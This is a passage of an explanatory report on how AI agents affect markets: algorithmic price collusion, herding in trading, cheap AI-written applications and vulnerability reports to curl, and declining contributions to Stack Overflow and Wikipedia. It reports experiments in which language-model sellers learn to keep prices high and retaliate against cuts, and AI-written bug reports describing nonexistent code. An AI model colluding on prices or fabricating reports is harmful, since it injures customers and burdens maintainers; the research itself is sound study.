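Critics also argue that the outcome depends on the details of the program. A program that rarely tries lower prices may keep a high one only because it has not learned that a cut would be more profitable. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that changing how the programs learn could change prices a great deal. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that their critics' programs explored mechanically, and that programs that explore at random do learn to collude. Their reply concedes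 that the method of exploration matters. But the punishments support it, since a program that had merely failed to explore would not be expected to cut its price after a rival's cut and then raise it again.

Bichler and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a more competitive market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible ways, including each with a copy of itself. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the pairings had settled at or near the competitive price. One program, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself. A firm choosing among these programs would probably not know which ones raise prices for its customers.

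### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody outside the companies knew which stations used it, so the researchers searched each station's record for a sudden change in how it set prices. Most of the changes they found came at about the time the software became available.

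Stations that adopt new software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because its local market is changing, in which case its profits might have risen anyway. To deal with this, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions in one town.

A 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that pricing software raised fuel stations' margins by 9%, but only at stations with a local competitor. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. For a station making 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add just over 2 cents to the pump price.

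The comparison with monopoly stations is the most convincing part of the study. If the software had raised profits only by predicting demand better, stations with no competitors should have benefited too. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers had to infer from prices which stations had the software. Using headquarters decisions would not remove the effect of other changes a brand made across all its stations at the same time. The researchers also could not observe what the programs learned, so the study does not establish that the software punished price cuts.

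### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without first training for thousands of rounds. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for one seller each in the market described above. They ran for 300 rounds, which would take less than two weeks at one price an hour. Each agent could see both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit but did not mention cooperation or that its competitor was also a program.

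The researchers wrote two versions of the instructions and ran each 21 times. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profits. The other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged $1.69 with the second version and were higher with the first, sometimes above $1.92. The first version also led to total profits close to what a single owner could make. A shopkeeper would probably think either version harmless.

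The agents wrote about avoiding price wars and set prices accordingly, which explains part of the result. Fish and colleagues tested this by rewinding runs to an early round and replacing an agent's notes with a warning about price wars. The agents then charged substantially more.

The problem persisted when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a newer model that reasons better than GPT-4, using the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged $1.79, or 22% above the competitive level, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive level to what a single owner would earn.

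Both sellers in that experiment used the same model with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when sellers differ, mainly using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one that ignores the future | 10% |
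| Two agents, one with less data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices. An agent that cannot see its competitor's past prices cannot reliably tell when to retaliate, which weakens its threat to do so. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model set a price and the smaller one followed. Prices were higher with three sellers than with two, although they took longer to settle, and they fell sharply with four or five. The German finding that margins rose only when both stations adopted the software fits the pattern of lower prices when sellers differ, but it does not prove that the cause was the same.

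The two studies' results seem to conflict on how patience affects prices. When Keppo and colleagues told agents to ignore the future, the agents charged the competitive price. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that early profit is better than late profit, prices hardly changed and the agents wrote more about price wars. The second instruction was much milder, so it may have drawn the agents' attention to the future without making them care less about it. A regulator could not safely assume that an instruction about patience would lower prices.

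How a firm connects a model to its market can affect prices as much as the model itself. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they read the full history of everyone's prices and set a new price every round. Other agents saw only a summary of their own past results. Every 25 rounds, they chose a probability for each price, and a program used those probabilities to pick the price in each round. When two of these agents competed, their prices moved towards the competitive level.

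Mixed pairs could produce a third pattern. One agent held its price very high, and the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win some back before raising it again. Both prices could stay above cost while they kept changing, so an investigator who looked only for steady, matching prices would miss the problem.

These experiments show that language models, including at least one from late 2025, can keep prices high without being told to. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in shops. Keppo and colleagues note that firms started using language models for pricing too recently for large-scale public data to exist. Real sellers also face more competitors, changing costs, and customers who may use their own shopping agents to find price cuts quickly.

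### How selling feeds on itself

In the lemonade market, the expectation of a reaction keeps prices steady. In a financial market, reactions can make prices fall faster. Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 2%, and many investors have programs that sell when prices fall. For every 1% fall, these programs sell enough shares to lower prices by another 0.4%. The first 2% fall then causes a further fall of 0.8%, which causes another of 0.32%, and so on. If κ is the further fall caused by each 1% fall, then

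$$\text{total fall}=\frac{\text{first fall}}{1-\kappa}$$

With κ = 0.4, the total fall is 3.3%. If twice as much money follows the same rule, κ rises to 0.8 and the total fall triples to 10%. At κ = 1 or more, the selling continues until something outside the loop stops it. The formula is Leontief's calculation for an economy with one sector.

According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), κ increases with the share of the market that agents manage, the proportion of that money under automatic selling rules, and the amount the rules sell after each price fall. It is lower in a market with many willing buyers. In real markets, however, a second sale of the same size usually moves the price less than the first. When Kohli included this effect in a full simulation, it kept the cascades from running out of control.

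This kind of selling predates AI agents. By October 1987, institutions managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell, and their selling contributed to that month's crash. In August 2007, investment funds that used similar statistical methods held many of the same shares and had to sell them at the same time.

### The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010

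The crash of May 6, 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off US shares in 15 minutes, is the best-documented case involving fast trading programs. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compares trading that day with the three days before it. It uses records of every transaction in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on or insure against changes in the S&P 500 share index. An early version of the paper sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts into six groups, including high-frequency traders.

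A large automated program sold E-mini contracts rapidly that afternoon. High-frequency traders did not start the fall, but Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 version of the paper that these traders contributed to it by trading immediately, ahead of slower participants. Suppose buyers will take only 100 more contracts at the current price. A fast program detects that these bids are about to run out and sells to the buyers first, so a slower seller has to accept the next price down. On a normal day this costs the slower seller a little. When thousands of people need to sell, it also makes the price fall sooner.

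Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' trading pattern did not change as prices fell. A regulator watching those programs on May 5 would therefore have seen much the same behaviour as on May 6. The market around them was different, so testing each program by itself would probably not have revealed its part in the crash.

### Why agents that share a model agree

Two investors who get advice from the same model are likely to hear similar things about the same company. Different models also overlap, because developers train them on much of the same text. Kohli divides the variation in agents' views of a share into three parts. The client's own circumstances account for 40%. Of the other 60%, 48% is common to all models and the rest is particular to one provider. If H is the chance that two clients picked at random use the same provider, the correlation between their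 agents' views is

$$0.6\times(0.48+0.52H)$$

In September 2026, one provider had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use, which makes H about 0.66 and the correlation 0.49. The average view of a million such agents then varies as much as the average view of about two independent investors (1 ÷ 0.49). Even if no two clients shared a provider, the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to about 3.5. These numbers are rough because the 40% is an assumption, the 48% comes from another simulation, and providers' shares of general chatbot use may differ from their shares of use for investing.

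Agents can also copy each other. In an information cascade, a trader whose own evidence favors selling buys anyway because the last few traders bought, which gives the next trader more reason to buy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a task that researchers had previously given to financial professionals. The models followed their own evidence 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades affected at most 9% of the models' decisions, compared with about 20% for people.

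That result is reassuring only if banks use the models as they come. When Hansen and Lee told the models how to maximise profit, the models began to join cascades whenever that was profitable. Even agents that never copy one another can make the same trade if the same model gives them all the same view.

### Similar views and simultaneous selling

Herding happens when many actors make the same move at the same time because they respond alike to the same signal. Kohli separates two kinds that people often confuse. In the first, agents with similar views may all sell one company's shares to buy another's, which distorts both prices but need not lower the whole market. In the second, agents with similar safety rules may all sell every share they hold on the same day, which does lower the whole market.

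The simulation contains 20 large US companies whose returns come from real market data from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. In the basic version, they manage 5% of the market. Half of the agents reduce their clients' shareholdings when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve a client's shareholdings when that client has lost more than 15%.

Kohli finds that when agents managed 1% of the market, their trading caused a five-day fall of more than 0.62% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.16% when they managed 15%. It did not rise when most clients used one provider. The agents barely changed ordinary volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a regulator who watched only volatility would miss the risk of larger falls.

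| Remedy | Change in the rare five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | 0% (±5) |
| More personal advice | +6% (±3) |
| Large random variation in each agent's views | +12% (±4) |
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Limit agents' trading on days of heavy trading | −35% (±4) |
| Give clients different selling rules | −52% (±6) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

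Making the agents' opinions more varied did not help, because their opinions did not cause them to sell together. Large random variation also made the agents trade so much that clients lost the equivalent of more than 2% a year. The remedies that worked changed how the agents sold. For example, agents that all sell when volatility passes 20% will sell on the same day. Varying their limits from 15% to 25% spreads the sales over a longer period and still protects each client. In the simulation, the three effective remedies together had no measurable cost to clients.

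The best remedy depends on what makes the agents sell. When every agent reacted to volatility, varying the rules reduced the rare fall by 65%, while spreading out the trades reduced it by 19%. When every agent reacted to its client's losses, spreading out the trades reduced it by 34%, and varying the rules had no clear effect. Clients with different portfolios already reach a 15% loss on different days, so varying the loss limit adds little.

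Having several providers helps when one of them fails. In a simulation, Kohli made one provider's model too pessimistic for five days, as false news might. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents and by 0.19% when it served 10%. Kohli also recommends using a variety of models to prevent agents from crowding into particular shares, but the simulations support this less well. Moving to ten equal providers had no clear effect on crowding, whereas making advice more personal reduced it by 10% to 15%.

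Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing a tenth of the market, and the agents deepened a fall of about 40% by 8.6 percentage points. They did not deepen the slower fall of 2008, because they sold early and bought again before the market bottomed.

The separation between views and selling is useful, but it depends partly on the views Kohli gave the agents. The agents usually disagreed about which shares to prefer. When every provider's model became pessimistic about the whole market at the same time, the market fell 1.22%, so shared views can also cause general selling. The simulation leaves out professional traders who might buy cheaply from the agents or sell ahead of them. The results come from one researcher's preprint, and nobody yet has enough data on real agents' trades to check them.

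### What trading firms and central banks are doing

In her speech *Agents of change* on June 30, 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She was more immediately worried about cyberattacks, but she also warned that trading agents that react similarly to the same triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis.

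Members of parliament had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that Breeden rejected the accusation in a letter published in April, which said tests would focus on herding that could worsen a sell-off. One of the remedies she raised in June was a "kill switch" that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The switch would act later than Kohli's remedies, which aim to prevent agents from selling together.

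The Bank is running its simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language models act as portfolio managers in an artificial market. BIS plans to compare them with agents that follow simple rules, find out what makes their trades similar, and test whether they amplify price movements under stress. The project's page, last updated on June 4, 2026, lists the work as ongoing. The comparison could test one of Kohli's main assumptions, because a language model that reads about falling prices might sell everything even without a rule to do so.

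## Applications, reports and other signals that become cheap to produce

Employers and software maintainers often judge strangers by how much effort their documents seem to have taken. AI tools remove most of that effort, so readers learn less from each document and have more of them to read. The best evidence comes from a freelance work website and an open-source software project. In most of this evidence, AI helped a person with writing or with searching code. Agents that also choose where to send the result could have larger effects.

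### Why a signal has to be costly

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that employers can learn about candidates from something that takes effort, such as a degree, even if it is of no use in the job. This works only if weak candidates need more effort than strong ones.

Suppose an employer offers a reward worth 10 to anyone who sends a carefully researched application. On the same scale, the time and effort of writing one amount to 6 for a strong candidate and 12 for a weak candidate. An AI agent reduces these to 0.5 and 1.

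| | Strong candidate | Weak candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from applying without an agent | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Gain from applying with an agent | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Only strong candidates apply without the agent, but everyone applies with it, so the employer can no longer use applications to tell strong candidates from weak ones. Applying still takes a weak candidate twice as much effort as a strong one, but this difference separates them only when the reward is worth the effort for the strong candidate and not for the weak one. The reward of 10 is now worth far more than the effort for both.

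The employer will eventually notice that weak candidates use the agent too, and will offer less. Suppose a strong candidate is worth 10 to the employer, a weak one is worth nothing, and one applicant in five is strong. The average applicant is worth 2, so the offer falls to 2. A strong candidate who uses the agent gains 1.5 instead of 4, while a weak one gains 1 instead of nothing. A strong candidate who writes her own application would put in effort worth 6 to earn 2, so other applicants' use of the agent leaves her worse off even if she doesn't use it.

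Strong candidates can also benefit if there are enough of them. If half the applicants are strong, the average applicant is worth 5, and a strong candidate with an agent gains 4.5, slightly more than before, because she no longer has to spend 6 to prove herself.

### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether cover letters worked like this on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short proposal. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and their 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, comparing the periods before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022.

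A language model measured the signal by scoring proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description. Questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero on those questions. The website's records also showed how long workers took to apply after opening a job description.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually tailored it better, and Galdin and Silbert found the same pattern when they compared proposals by the same worker. Raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, when the average bid was $149. Workers who put in more effort were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers could therefore learn something useful from proposals, even though workers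 spent only about a minute and a half on the average one.

After ChatGPT's release, the average tailoring score rose from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, but employers valued tailoring less. From late March 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only about $15 to employers, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower.

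These comparisons do not show who lost work as a result, because ChatGPT may also have changed how workers did their jobs and which jobs employers posted. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated a model of the market from the earlier data and used it to simulate what would happen if proposals carried no information and nothing else changed.

| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring rate of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
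| Hiring rate of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Hiring rate per posted job | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain from the market | up by less than 1% |

More able workers lose out because they tend to have slightly higher costs, which makes it harder for them to compete on price. Their ratings and other visible characteristics do little to set them apart, since these explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Employers get less able workers but pay them less, so they end up about as well off as before.

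The real effects are probably smaller than the simulated ones, because employers still valued tailoring to some extent in 2024. The website's records only partly match the simulation. The average winning bid fell from $113 to $108, about as much as the model predicts, but the job completion rate fell by only about 1%. AI may have helped weaker programmers finish their work, which would hide a change in whom employers hired.

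*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the website's AI writing tool, which launched on April 19, 2023 for workers on the more expensive membership plans. The paper used data on 5.8 million applications over 240 days. After the launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters that workers wrote without the tool, since employers could not see who had used it. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. The paper found no change in overall hiring or wages, but it had less than five months of post-launch data.

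### One applicant with help, or all of them

An earlier experiment seems to point the other way. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who joined an online labour market in June and July 2021. A random half got software that corrected their spelling and grammar and suggested clearer phrasing. They were 8% more likely to find work than the other half (confidence interval 3% to 13%). Employers rated both groups about 8.84 out of ten. If the software had misled employers into hiring weaker workers, the ratings for the group that used it should have been lower.

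This is partly because the tools did different things. Van Inwegen and colleagues argue that better writing helps an employer understand the facts in a résumé. Software that corrects the grammar leaves those facts in place, but when it writes a whole proposal, it removes the effort that made the proposal informative.

The two studies also measure different effects. Suppose ten equally good workers apply for one job, so each has a 10% chance. If one of them gets a tool that makes the employer twice as likely to choose her as any other applicant, her chance rises to 18% and everyone else's falls to 9%. If all ten get the tool, each has a 10% chance again. In an experiment that gave the tool to five of them, those five would each be twice as likely to be hired as the others (13.3% against 6.7%), although there would still be only one job.

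Van Inwegen and colleagues could not measure this displacement, but they expect it to be small, and perhaps welcome if newcomers take work from established workers. The Freelancer.com tool may have had both kinds of effect. Workers with access to it got about 5% more callbacks, although Cui and colleagues consider this estimate only suggestive. Meanwhile, the link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by about half overall.

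### More documents to read

When writing takes less effort, people also produce more documents, which can cause problems even if the quality of the documents does not change. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers seriously considered about 12 of the 29 and 17 of the 63, so each applicant's chance of being considered fell.

AI cannot explain all of this increase. The later period had 46% more workers, who each sent 23% more applications. It also had 17% fewer jobs, partly because it was a few months shorter. Some workers may have joined because applying had become easier, which would be a rebound effect, but others would have joined anyway.

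Employers can also use AI to produce more job posts. Cui and colleagues describe a study by Wiles and Horton (2025) in which employers who had AI help with writing posts advertised more jobs, but the number of matches with workers did not rise.

### Security reports to curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In April 2019 the project began to pay people who reported vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 of them and ended the payments on January 31, 2026. Stenberg, in *Tag Archives*, a collection of posts from his blog, explains that over 15% of reports used to identify a real vulnerability, but that this fell below 5% in 2025. Daniel Stenberg founded curl and still leads its development.

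A detailed vulnerability report once signaled effort, because its author had to understand the code. AI can now write one that looks just as thorough. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives an example of a report in which the faulty function did not exist and the crash had never happened. Shortly before the curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports, it received seven within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

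Stenberg suspected that paying for reports attracted bad ones. But Ruby, Node and Rails also paid for reports and had no meaningful increase over the same year, so payment alone cannot explain the problem.

The quality of the reports then recovered, while their number kept growing. The figures below come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), his earlier posts, and *Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen.

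| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Over 15% |
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About one a day | 15–16% |

At the 2025 rate, curl would receive about 175 reports a year, fewer than 9 of them real vulnerabilities. At the spring 2026 rate, it would receive 365, about 55 of them real. Reports that turned out not to be vulnerabilities would still nearly double, from about 166 to 310, although some would identify ordinary bugs.

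Stenberg credits the recovery mainly to better AI tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Maintainers of many other projects saw the same improvement, which supports his view, because curl's decision to stop paying could hardly have changed the reports they received.

Good reports take longer to handle than bad ones, and Stenberg estimates that each takes hours to days. Reports reached about ten a day in October 2026, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At four hours each, that would occupy five people full-time. The project cannot easily recruit them, because the work is confidential and requires rare skills. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that the project cannot ignore the reports either, because they are typically accurate and ignoring real flaws would leave users exposed.

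Reports that identify real bugs can still overstate their severity. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how, in November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code for flaws sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The project had asked for the scan. According to Stenberg's *Tag Archives*, its maintainers confirmed only five of the vulnerabilities. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The remaining report described the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

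### Papers and peer reviews

Scientific conferences treat a careful paper as evidence that its authors did the research, and a detailed review as evidence that an expert read the paper. AI can make both easier to produce. A conference that receives 10,000 papers and needs three reviews of each needs 30,000 reviews, or 60,000 if authors use agents to write twice as many papers. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each has to spend half as long on a paper or let a language model do some of the work. Good papers would then get lower-quality reviews, even if the average paper were no worse.

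The conference could require authors to write three reviews for every paper they submit, so that the supply of reviews keeps up with submissions. Someone who submitted 20 papers would have to write 60 reviews. But if an agent can write those too, the rule no longer discourages them from submitting so many papers, and the editors can't tell which reviews come from someone who read the paper.

### How receivers respond, and who pays

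A fee makes a signal costly again, but a flat fee is hard to set. In the job candidate example, where the signal now costs strong candidates 0.5 and weak ones 1, the fee would have to be between 9 and 9.5 to deter only the weak ones.

A refundable deposit separates skilled people from careless ones better if the receiver can check who was right. Suppose reporters pay a deposit of 20 and get it back if the flaw is real. Skilled reporters who are right 80% of the time lose 4 on average, while careless ones who are right 5% of the time lose 19. With a reward of 10, only the skilled reporters would report. But a skilled student without 20 to spare could not report. Stenberg rejected charging reporters partly because it would keep out some people with genuine findings. He also expected international payments and refund disputes to create more work.

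Ending the rewards also hurts honest reporters, who received an average of more than $1,100 for each of the 87 vulnerabilities. A researcher with a salary from a security company can carry on without that money more easily than one who works alone.

Caps limit the number of submissions, regardless of quality. In October, curl reduced the number of proposed code changes a contributor can have open at once to two, whether or not they use AI. Freelancer.com capped workers' bids before it launched its writing tool, but workers could pay for a higher cap. Free members could send 6 bids a month, while those paying $8.95 a month could send 100 and use the tool.

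Other measures depend on knowing who the sender is. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, Stenberg made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. An identity check would make bans more effective, but would exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reason to stay anonymous. Public ridicule discouraged some bad reports, but one target told Stenberg it had ruined his professional life.

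A live interview is harder to fake than a letter, but it also takes the employer's time. Interviewing 63 applicants for 15 minutes each would take almost 16 hours, for a job that pays about $108. Employers will therefore interview only a few people, and may choose those with the best work history or someone they already know. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial jobs instead, so that employers can learn about workers from what they do.

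Automated screening takes less effort, but it can repeat the sender's mistakes. Stenberg finds that AI is good at spotting bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security. A program that ranked curl's reports might overrate the same harmless bugs as the program that wrote them. The curl project also uses AI tools to look for flaws in its own code, which leaves fewer for others to report.

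Receivers can also stop accepting submissions for a while. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except that customers with paid support contracts still got full service (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). Anyone else who found a serious flaw had to wait until August to report it. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says the pause may have been the project's best decision in a long while, but he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited from it.

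Since October 26, curl has handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, so anyone can help assess and fix them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) presents this as a way to cope with the number of reports. Attackers can read the reports too, but secrecy may no longer offer much protection. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the program HAProxy, argues that anyone with widely available tools can find the same flaw the next day. Users who are slow to install updates bear the main risk.

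### Who gains when signals are cheap

Signals that take effort to produce can shut out the people an employer most wants to find. A skilled programmer who writes poor English might need as much effort to produce a good cover letter as a weak programmer who writes well. In Spence's model, she is a strong candidate with a signaling cost of 12, and an agent that lowers this cost to 1 lets her apply.

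Both writing tools helped weaker writers most. In the experiment by van Inwegen and colleagues, it was mainly the worst résumés that improved. On Freelancer.com, workers who had written generic letters improved their tailoring more than those who already wrote well. Careful writers still kept some advantage. Cui and colleagues found that workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get an offer. The editing may not have caused the offers, though, since people may put more work into applications for jobs that suit them.

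Whether outsiders get more work depends on what employers look at instead of proposals. Newcomers have no work history, so Cui and colleagues warn that a shift towards reputation could favour established workers. Prejudice could also matter more. All else equal, employers in Galdin and Silbert's data treated a worker from South Asia like one from an English-speaking country who charged about $49 more. The estimate cannot separate prejudice from beliefs about quality, but a worker facing either could once improve her chances with a well-researched proposal. However, in the simulation without proposals, hiring changed much less between such groups than between more and less able workers.

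Outsiders have a better chance when the receiver can check what they send, as when a stranger reports a flaw in curl and can prove it is real. An employer cannot tell from a letter whether a job applicant will do good work. AI has probably helped more people find flaws in curl, and its users benefit when the maintainers fix them. But someone has to do the checking, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the code their agents wrote. When contributors cannot answer questions about that code, the maintainers have to work out the answers themselves.

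## Websites and communities that agents draw on

AI agents and chat assistants get much of their knowledge from websites that people write for one another, such as Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow. When someone gets an answer from an AI system instead of visiting one of these sites, the site loses a reader, and perhaps a contributor or a customer. People have almost stopped posting new questions on Stack Overflow since ChatGPT's release, and in a randomised experiment, AI summaries in Google's search results reduced clicks to other websites. Most of the evidence is about chat assistants and search summaries, while the main work on coding agents is a theoretical model.

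### The contribution loop

A programmer might get an error message that nobody has written about. Ten years ago she might have posted it on Stack Overflow, where a stranger's answer would have helped everyone who later searched for it. Now she asks an AI agent, which solves the problem in a private conversation. She is better off, but the next person to search the web finds nothing, so her use of the agent indirectly harms him even if he never uses AI.

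If agents answer enough questions from public sources, they could start a feedback loop, though each step needs its own evidence. Fewer people would visit those sources, so fewer would contribute, donate or see advertisements. The sources might then shrink or close, leaving later agents with less to draw on.

| Step | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people visit | An experiment that shows AI answers to some people and hides them from others | A randomised experiment on search summaries |
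| Fewer people contribute or pay | A comparison with similar sites that AI affects less | A good comparison for Stack Overflow, only trends for Wikipedia |
| Sources shrink or close | Closure rates among sites more and less exposed to AI | Individual cases |
| Later agents have less to draw on | Tests of agents on subjects that people no longer discuss in public | Arguments rather than measurements |

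The last step could also slow the loop, because people would have a reason to ask each other again if agents started to give worse answers. But a forum needs experts who check it regularly, and they may have left by then. Like the ant colony in Vandermeer's model, a community that has collapsed may not recover when conditions improve a little.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users mostly lived where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at then. The comparison ran from January 2022 to May 2023 and used the equation

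$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t})=\alpha_p+\lambda_t+\beta T_{p,t}+\varepsilon_{p,t}$$

α_p accounts for some sites being busier than others, and λ_t for events that affect every site in week t, such as holidays. T is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. So β measures how much more Stack Overflow changed than the other sites did. The estimate was −0.163, an average fall of 1 − e^(−0.163), or 15%, relative to the other sites over the six months. The standard error implies a range of about 5% to 24%. The effect grew as more people took up ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023.

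The true effect may have been larger, because some people in Russia and China reached ChatGPT through VPNs. The comparison's weak point is that only one site was fully exposed to ChatGPT. If something else had driven people away from Stack Overflow in the same months, the estimate of ChatGPT's effect would have included that too.

The proportion of questions with negative votes stayed the same, which suggests that the missing posts were not mainly bad ones. Posts by people who had posted up to 100 times before fell by about a fifth, while posts by newcomers fell by only about 8%. Experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, perhaps because fewer readers were there to appreciate their answers. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that a parallel study by Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall among newcomers. Both studies found bigger falls for some programming languages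 than for others. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' study, the biggest falls were among widely used languages such as Python, which ChatGPT handled best.

Activity on Stack Overflow has since fallen much further, according to figures from the site's public database reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
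| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

The busiest month was March 2014, with 207,204 questions. The database leaves out deleted questions, so earlier months were probably busier than they look. It also does not count readers, and many people may still use the 24 million questions already on the site.

Stack Overflow did not expect this. In a 2023 post about its traffic, the company predicted that AI would create more programmers, who would ask new questions and bring more users to the site.

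### The decline before ChatGPT and the loss of easy questions

The number of questions asked on Stack Overflow was already falling before ChatGPT, by about 141,000 a year between 2016 and 2022. At that rate, people would have asked about 912,000 questions in 2025, more than eight times as many as they did. The earlier trend therefore accounts for about a third of the fall since 2022.

Harsh moderation, which some people blame for the site's decline, may have made the fall steeper, because people put up with an unfriendly forum when they have nowhere else to ask. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. But moderation was harsh long before 2022, so it cannot explain the timing by itself. Reddit, where people go partly for company, has had no comparable decline.

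Another possibility is that the site lost only easy questions, which few people would miss. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, posted from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The code in the questions also became more complex. Basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, on which AI models had the most training data.

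But these are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. Stack Overflow received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and 3,314 in December 2025. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell 89%, from about 16,700 a month to 1,800. This rough estimate suggests that the site has lost most of its hard questions as well as nearly all of its easy ones.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

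In *New User Trends on Wikipedia*, published in October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. Traffic that looked human had surged around May 2025, mostly from Brazil. The foundation found that much of this traffic came from bots designed to avoid detection, and it noticed the fall in human views only after correcting its count. According to the Pew Research Center, bots and other automated visitors viewed more than 88 billion Wikipedia pages in 2025.

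The Wikimedia Foundation's latest update, *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (November 19, 2026), reports that human readership is still falling, particularly among people who arrive from search engines, but that changes in bot detection make it hard to tell by how much.

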